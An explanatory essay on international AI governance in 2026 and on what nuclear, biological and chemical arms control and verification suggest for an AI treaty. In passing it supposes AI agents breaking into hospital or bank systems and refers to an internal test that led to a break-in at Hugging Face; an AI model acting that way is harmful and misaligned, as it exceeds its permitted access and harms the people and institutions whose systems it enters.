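The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All UN members could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of those countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked mainly about AI adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

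The dialogue produced a summary by its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, but no negotiated agreement. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, when the panel's next annual report is due, and the dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

Across the more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups, including companies and civil society, put safety first. A summary can obscure this disagreement by welcoming both priorities, but deciding how to divide a budget between them would expose it.

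### Bridgetown

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Norway and Finland persuaded 22 countries to declare that AI must remain under human control and to consider a new international institution that would set standards and enable verification. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the declaration.

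On 23 November, Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. He called on governments to develop a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wants countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses.

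Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the framework as a structure in which countries could build their own safety systems, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The framework would not be a treaty or a regulation. The organisers hadn't planned a negotiated outcome, and the closing call to action contained no firm promises of money.

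Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence that either Washington or Beijing had committed to the framework. It is still a proposal, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it. Incident reporting may be the most promising part, because it requires little of most countries. Washington has also moved toward incident reporting at home. In October, a new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

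### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first international treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the early signatories included the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU. Japan and Canada signed in 2025.

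Parties must ensure that the use of AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks before and during use, give people harmed by an AI system a way to complain, and consider whether to ban some uses. These duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the same duties or address the risks through "other appropriate measures", a compromise that gave governments a lot of discretion.

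The convention has large exemptions. Parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law. It doesn't cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in would therefore be covered only if someone could show that it could interfere with one of these.

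The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. That hadn't happened by the end of 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature. It has no court or inspectors of its own, and parties will mostly report to one another. It was not meant to limit the development of dangerous models, so judging it by that standard would be unfair. But it shows the kind of compromise that makes a treaty acceptable to many governments, since their own security services can ignore most of it.

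### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to begin in 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed such negotiations before the parties met in Geneva in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. European diplomats cited in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) said Britain, Japan, South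 Korea, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without saying whether it would be binding. Countries that wanted firm rules had softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

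Geneva was the place for the United States and China to start putting the Shenzhen understanding on military AI into writing, if they were serious about it. The American position there suggests that the United States prefers a principle it can interpret for itself.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the convention. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks on these weapons. Governments tired of the consensus rule negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the convention in 1997. Many armies gave up their mines as a result, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave in 2025 because they feared Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could stigmatize them, but it wouldn't bind the countries that build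 most of them.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in the same city. Chinese officials say it will give countries a place to cooperate on innovation, help members build their own AI capabilities and narrow the "intelligence gap". They contrast it with exclusive clubs.

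Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and considered the launch more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. However, the discussion took place within days of the signing, so the organisation had hardly had time to do anything. One suggestion was that China has done more for other countries by publishing open-weight models than through diplomacy. That seems right, and it also explains the appeal of China's offer, since a government can download such a model today and keep it even if it falls out with Beijing.

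An organisation headquartered in Shanghai doesn't fit well with China's preference for the UN as the main channel, although Beijing can reply that the organisation is meant to support the UN's work on capacity. The American counterpart is Pax Silica, the supply chain coalition. The same experts questioned what it offers its members, many of whom wanted assurances that they would keep access to American models. That worry was reasonable, because the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals earlier in the year.

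### Why Washington refuses global rules

The Trump administration objects in principle to governing AI through international bodies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration believes that AI will bring growth and medical advances if people can adopt it quickly, and that international bureaucracies would slow adoption. It also fears that authoritarian governments would use common rules to justify censorship and surveillance. Global limits would also mostly restrict Americans, since American companies lead the industry.

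The United States still cooperates with other countries on AI. In June 2026 it signed a joint statement with 34 of them supporting a pro-growth approach. The fear of authoritarian influence is reasonable, because a UN body would have to give China and Russia a voice, but it is a weaker argument against the scientific panel, which can't regulate anyone and doesn't make recommendations. Even if the United States refuses global rules, American companies still have to obey European law when they sell in Europe.

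Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered to act as an "honest broker" for a single set of principles and standards for frontier AI, and plans to make this the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency. Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", so Britain would probably have to keep the principles voluntary to get American support.

### What developing countries want

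Developing countries have different complaints. Most have no frontier developers to regulate, and their governments worry about missing the benefits of AI while suffering its accidents. High-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited before the Bridgetown summit. A hospital in a country without such a team may have nobody to call if an AI agent breaks into its systems.

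Guterres has proposed a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, with a target of $3 billion. He pointed out that this is less than 1% of one large technology company's annual revenue, according to Mediafax's *Secretarul general al ONU solicită 3 miliarde*. At about $35,000 per chip, it would buy:

$3,000,000,000 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 86,000 H100s

That is about 640 chips for each of the 134 countries in Oweke's bloc, even if the fund spent nothing on buildings, electricity or staff. A country could use 640 chips to run open-weight models for its schools and hospitals or to test foreign models, but not to train a frontier model. Participants in Bridgetown suggested that countries in a region share chips, which would make more sense for small states. No donor has yet promised the money.

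Building capacity can also improve safety. A UN panel brief published just before the Bridgetown summit found that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Developers in California are unlikely to notice most of these failures. Countries that can test models in their own languages would protect their people and find faults that the large institutes miss.

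Mottley went further. She agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. She wants that right to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados has about 280,000 people, so a large developer could decline to sell there. President Emmanuel Macron of France similarly told the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders have signed, before they get access to markets. If the EU adopted that condition, developers would find it much harder to refuse and give up the market.

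## What does nuclear arms control show?

People who propose an international agreement on AI often point to nuclear weapons, which rival governments first tried to bring under common control in 1946. That attempt failed, and later attempts have had mixed results.

The fissile material in a nuclear bomb is either plutonium, which forms inside reactors, or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment, usually in centrifuges, raises that share to 3–5% for most reactor fuel and about 90% for weapons, and the same centrifuges can produce both. Most nuclear controls concentrate on fissile material because it is the hardest part of a bomb to make.

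### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had the bomb. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed giving an international authority a monopoly on the dangerous parts of nuclear technology. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the plan relied more on ownership than on inspection. Inspectors would not have to work out what each government's uranium plants were really for, because any plant not run by the authority would be a violation.

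Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the authority control the world's uranium and thorium, run all dangerous plants, and license harmless activities such as medical research. He also added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, a provision the committee had deliberately left out. In return, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share what it knew, but only once the controls were working.

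Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different sequence. His draft convention would have given governments three months to destroy their bombs, according to *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable from that evening.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | An international authority takes control of uranium and dangerous plants | All governments ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks |
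| Later step | The United States gives up its bombs | Governments work out controls |
| Punishment | No veto | Security Council members keep their veto |

Either order would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet project had stopped. In February 1947, Gromyko told the UN Security Council that a control system would inevitably take time and that the ban shouldn't wait for it, according to the *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He had earlier called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated, according to a newspaper report in *Atomic Energy Control* (Papers Past).

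A better order of steps probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. In November 1946 Stalin approved adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal, according to Soviet archives discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, but only within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. He had also started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin wouldn't have given it up. The Americans weren't flexible either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that by mid-1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had, and that there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail.

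The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1964 Britain, France and China had tested bombs too. In 1963 President Kennedy had said he feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, was based on a bargain instead of the earlier idea of international ownership.

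Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them (Article II) and to accept checks (Article III). They keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and other parties are to help them get it (Article IV). All parties promise to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but with no deadline (Article VI). Only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

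Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only partly responsible, because American security guarantees also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and any party can leave with three months' notice.

Many countries without nuclear weapons complain that the five nuclear-weapon states haven't kept their promise to pursue disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but all five are modernising their arsenals. The five also face lighter checks. For example, the additional inspection agreement the UK government published in 2018 requires information about British uranium mines only if they produce for a country without nuclear weapons.

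### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, uses accounting, monitoring and inspection, together called safeguards, to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A government first declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and how each plant works, and inspectors then compare the building with the design.

The operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. At the end of each period, it works out how much material is missing:

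material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors check a nuclear plant's records against the material on site by counting items, weighing them and sending samples to a laboratory. The difference is rarely zero, even when nobody has diverted any material, because some of it sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements.

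The IAEA plans this work around the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. The IAEA's glossary also estimates how long it would take to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. The goals for detecting a theft or diversion come from the 2001 edition, and apply unless the IAEA has concluded that a country has no undeclared material:

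| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

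A country that already had plutonium metal could therefore finish its bomb parts before the IAEA was due to notice. Safeguards deter countries by raising the risk of getting caught, but they don't physically stop anyone. Critics also think the quantities are too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites a proposal to cut those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg.

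Inspectors don't have to check everything. Suppose a store has 200 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each. A government that wanted a significant quantity would have to empty eight of them. For a 90% chance of finding at least one empty container, the IAEA's "high" level, inspectors must open about:

200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/8)) ≈ 50 containers

Large plants that process liquids and powders are much harder. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg, inspectors can't treat every small discrepancy as theft. If they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want a 90% chance of noticing a real loss, the smallest loss they can reliably detect is:

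(1.64 + 1.28) × 80 ≈ 234 kg

That is 29 significant quantities, so the IAEA can't rely on an annual balance at such a plant. It also does more frequent balances and uses cameras and its own instruments.

Safeguards also have legal gaps. A country without nuclear weapons may withdraw uranium from safeguards to power submarines, because the NPT bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear material. In India, Israel and Pakistan, the IAEA checks only the items that each government has agreed to put under safeguards. It concluded that all of these items remained in peaceful use in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, but that conclusion does not cover the three countries' weapons.

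### Sites that nobody declared

Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it used an electromagnetic method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections didn't cover.

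North Korea told the IAEA in its first declaration, in 1992, that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Chemical analysis of samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. The IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites that seemed to contain nuclear waste, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had caught North Korea early, but other governments couldn't agree on a way to stop it, which was the problem Baruch had worried about.

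In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA later established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. In significant quantities, this is:

440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

Inspectors had known the amount of this uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but after the attacks they could no longer verify where it was. Nuclear accounting can be very precise, but it depends heavily on inspectors having access.

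The IAEA responded to Iraq with a programme for checking that declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 this led to the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that countries can add to their safeguards. Governments that accept it must also report uranium mines, nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for particles that reveal past enrichment. In countries with a protocol in force, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use, not just that nobody has removed any from declared plants.

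The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and according to the IAEA, 136 countries had one in force around 2020. The agency also complained that its funding hadn't kept pace with demand. Iran applied the protocol from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021 without ever ratifying it, and stopped both times during disputes with other governments. Inspections work best when a government wants to convince others that it is complying. South Africa, for example, dismantled its six bombs before joining the NPT in 1991, then opened its records and sites to the IAEA.

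### Suppliers and the Khan network

Safeguards check what a country does with nuclear technology after it gets it. Suppliers can also refuse to sell. In May 1974 India exploded a device that used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor, which India had promised to use only for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful explosion. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and published common guidelines in 1978. The group became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and now has 48 members, including China.

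The guidelines have two parts. The first lists reactors, nuclear material and specialised equipment, which members should sell to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. Members added the second in 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, to cover dual-use goods such as precision machine tools. The group has no treaty, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. The group can also make exceptions for political reasons. In 2008, under American pressure, it allowed its members to sell civilian nuclear technology to India, the country whose test had led to the group's creation.

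Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed how to get around supplier controls. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch company that served the European enrichment firm Urenco, and he took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan. Pakistan bought many of the parts in Europe, often one by one, so that no single order revealed that it was building an enrichment plant. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

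The network routed goods through Dubai and had parts made in countries with weak export laws. A factory in Malaysia made thousands of centrifuge components for Libya, apparently without its managers knowing what they were for. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had the *BBC China*, a ship carrying some of these components, diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later and handed over a bomb design it had bought from the network.

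Supplier controls evidently failed to stop Pakistan from enriching uranium, and the A. Q. Khan network operated for well over a decade before governments broke it up. Still, the controls made enrichment slower and more expensive. Libya had paid for a complete centrifuge plant but never got one working. In April 2004 the Security Council required every country to adopt export controls on nuclear-related goods, because a supplier group's controls don't reach factories in countries outside the group.

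### How the superpowers checked each other

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, without any inspections. Each monitored the other with its own satellites and listening posts, which diplomats called "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide missiles from it. This limited what the agreement could cover, because satellite images could show how many silos and submarines each side had, but not how many warheads were inside a missile.

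Inspections began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, for a total of 185. Inspectors also counted the missiles at the start, watched their destruction and were permanently stationed outside one missile factory in each country.

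The factory at Votkinsk in Russia made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked very much like that of the banned SS-20, so American inspectors installed an X-ray machine at the gate to check inside the containers. At missile bases, they used neutron detectors to tell the two missiles apart, because the SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had only one.

Both the United States and the Soviet Union disliked intrusive inspections. Earlier in the negotiations, American negotiators had asked for inspections anywhere at any time. When Soviet leaders began to accept intrusive inspection, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could also ask to enter secret American factories, and they reduced their demand.

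New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. It allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base, have its nose cone removed and count the warheads, which the hosts kept under covers to protect the design. The two countries made 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020, and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about movements and changes in their nuclear forces.

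Inspections never resumed. Russia refused to allow them in 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits. The treaty could be extended only once, and it had been, so it expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, and President Trump had said that sounded like a good idea, but they never signed a formal agreement.

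When the treaty expired, Trump called for a new, "modernized" one. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Satellites can still count missiles and submarines, but neither country has inspectors who can count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The United States wants China to join any new treaty. China has so far refused, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. It has never accepted inspections of its weapons.

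### Are chips like fissile material?

Like fissile material, AI chips are physical objects that officials can count and few organisations can make. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that checking an AI treaty would plausibly raise problems familiar from nuclear arms control, such as tracking dual-use items across a whole country without exposing secrets. It also predicted that governments would accept only less burdensome checks for AI, because they gave the subject a low priority. AI may have become a higher priority since then, as many leaders raised it at the UN in 2026, but admitting inspectors is a much larger commitment than giving a speech.

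The comparison is weaker for setting limits. The IAEA used the same thresholds, 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235, in the 2001 and 2022 editions of its glossary because the physics of a bomb hadn't changed. The US government revised its first limits on AI chips after a year, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a given model needs. A treaty limit on computing power would therefore have to be renegotiated regularly.

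Nuclear activity is also easier to observe from outside than AI development. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that one country can verify another's nuclear tests and missile deployments without the other's permission. Large data centres are visible too, but once someone has trained a model, copying it leaves nothing as visible as a missile silo.

Nuclear technology and AI also have very different owners. Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, when its commercial value was unclear, whereas private companies lead AI and already sell it throughout the economy. When Baruch proposed international ownership of the world's dangerous nuclear plants, there was hardly any nuclear industry to oppose it. Inspecting a technology that many industries use also risks revealing far more commercial and military secrets than inspecting a few enrichment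 plants.

Harmful uses of both nuclear technology and AI are hard to tell from harmless ones, but nuclear inspectors have better evidence. A centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and inspectors can sample the uranium to measure how far it has been enriched. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control depends on such physical measurements, which experts can confirm independently, and that there is no comparable way to detect harm from AI before it happens. Methods for examining a model's inner workings aren't yet reliable enough to convince all experts. This is a strong objection to treaties that limit what models can do, but a weaker one to treaties that limit how many chips a country has, since inspectors can count chips.

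Advocates of an AI treaty still find encouragement in the nuclear record. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argues in *Cold War to Code War* that the missile talks of the 1970s showed that bitter rivals can cooperate on a threat to their existence. They can, but the superpowers had a reason to limit missiles that may not apply to AI. As Zaidi and Dafoe explain, more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, so the superpowers could accept a limit without feeling much less safe. Nobody has identified a similar point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

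## What do the biological and chemical weapons treaties show?

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on two rare materials. Biological and chemical weapons are harder to police, because vaccine plants and paint factories use many of the same microbes and chemicals. Governments banned both kinds of weapon, but they created inspectors for only one of the bans:

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
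|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1972 | 1993 |
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | 3 at first, later 4 | About 500 |
| Reports by members | Annual, but many don't file | Compulsory |
| Inspections | None | Routine and challenge |

### A ban that depends on purpose

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) may not develop, make or keep microbes and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion, because legality depends on purpose rather than substance. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The rule also covers new microbes, including those made with techniques developed after it was drafted, such as genetic engineering. The drawback is that finding anthrax in a laboratory doesn't by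 itself prove a violation.

The BWC has no inspectors largely because governments thought they were giving up little. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* explains that many countries kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks and would give them up only with reliable assurance that others had done the same. Biological weapons seemed easier to ban, so Britain and the United States proposed to ban them first. President Nixon had already renounced them in November 1969. The Soviet Union, which regarded foreign inspectors as spies, accepted a separate treaty in 1971. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the text, partly because it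 considered the controls inadequate.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and violated it from the start. Around 1972 its leaders decided to use genetic engineering to create a new generation of weapons, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organisation founded in 1973.

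Estimates of the programme's size vary widely. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Biological Weapons* gives 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) gives over 50,000 people for Biopreparat alone. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. Some of these sites also did civilian work, so the totals depend on whom one counts. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies says that the Defence Ministry's part of the programme was larger and more important than the civilian part, and that outsiders still know little about the ministry's work.

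In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned the full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, but Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have since claimed that it was purely defensive.

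The lack of inspections may also have hurt the United States, which kept its promise. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, an American disinformation campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the United States had never stopped its programme. Nixon had stopped it, but he had no agreed way to prove this to Moscow.

### The protocol that failed

Members began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995. The chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text of about 200 pages in March 2001. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, some vaccine plants and their high-security laboratories. A new organisation would have visited some of these at random and investigated suspicious sites or outbreaks when a member asked.

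That July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said that changes to it wouldn't help. His main objection was that the protocol would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities" (quoted by Wasil and colleagues). The United States also worried about trade secrets, since a visitor to a drug factory might learn how a company grows a valuable microbe. And it feared that declarations about biodefence would show enemies which diseases the country was poorly prepared for.

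Supporters, including America's European allies, replied that nobody had promised certain detection. A cheater would have had to lie in a formal declaration and then stay consistent with that lie through years of visits. Hosts could have limited what visitors saw, as chemical companies were already doing under the chemical weapons treaty. On biodefence, supporters argued that secrecy makes defensive work look offensive. They also complained that American negotiators had pushed for weaker visits and then rejected the text as too weak.

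In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment on the open market, to learn whether terrorists could do this unnoticed. The project supports Mahley's point about undeclared sites, but it was also the sort of work that looks suspicious when a government hides it. His argument shows that the protocol would have missed some violations, but not that having no protocol was better, unless visits would have given governments false confidence or revealed valuable secrets.

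### Declarations, a working group and an AI proposal

Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been supposed to file annual "confidence-building" declarations about their laboratories, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks. The share doing so first passed half in the 2020s. Nobody checks the contents, and the Soviet Union filed declarations while running a secret biological weapons programme. The treaty's support unit, set up in 2006 with three full-time staff, mainly collects the forms and organises meetings.

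In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group to strengthen the treaty. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, 93.5% of its draft report was agreed or provisionally agreed, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by independent observer Richard Guthrie. But the group works by consensus, and no government has to honour the agreed paragraphs if members can't agree on the rest. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Importing countries also want to challenge refusals of export licences, but exporting countries consider these refusals their own decision.

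The group's last session is due from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027. Even if the group fully succeeded, it would create only a scientific advisory body, a technical cooperation body and another working group to discuss verification. A few delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

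President Trump seemed to change the American position in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the attention from a head of state. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) advised other governments to use the political opening instead of studying the details of the proposal.

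The United States gave few details of the system that Trump had announced when the BWC meeting took place in December 2025. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post by a veteran observer of the BWC meetings, reports that the United States submitted no working paper and instead held a lunchtime event. There, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said that AI could also "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he presented no plan for Trump's system. AI tools could help sort through public data, but they can't inspect laboratories that governments keep closed.

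### How the chemical treaty works

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has the same general-purpose criterion, but it adds lists that tell companies and inspectors where to look. There are three schedules, ranked roughly by danger and by how much industry needs the chemicals. These are the usual annual thresholds for a plant:

| Schedule | Example | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
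| 1: weapons and close relatives | Sarin | Nearly all production | All declared sites |
| 2: ingredients with limited civilian use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals must also report, because they could switch production. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compare a plant's records and equipment with its declaration and may take samples. Before the pandemic they made about 240 industrial inspections a year at some 5,000 eligible plants:

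5,000 ÷ 240 ≈ 21 years between visits, on average

The OPCW visits the more dangerous plants more often, so an ordinary chemical factory may wait even longer. Routine inspections can't catch every cheater, but they make it risky to use a declared factory for weapons, which gives a cheating government a reason to build a secret one.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's greatest success is the destruction of declared weapons stocks. Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. Inspectors watched the destruction, and the United States destroyed the last of these stocks on 7 July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. Members also declared 97 production plants and have verifiably destroyed most of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

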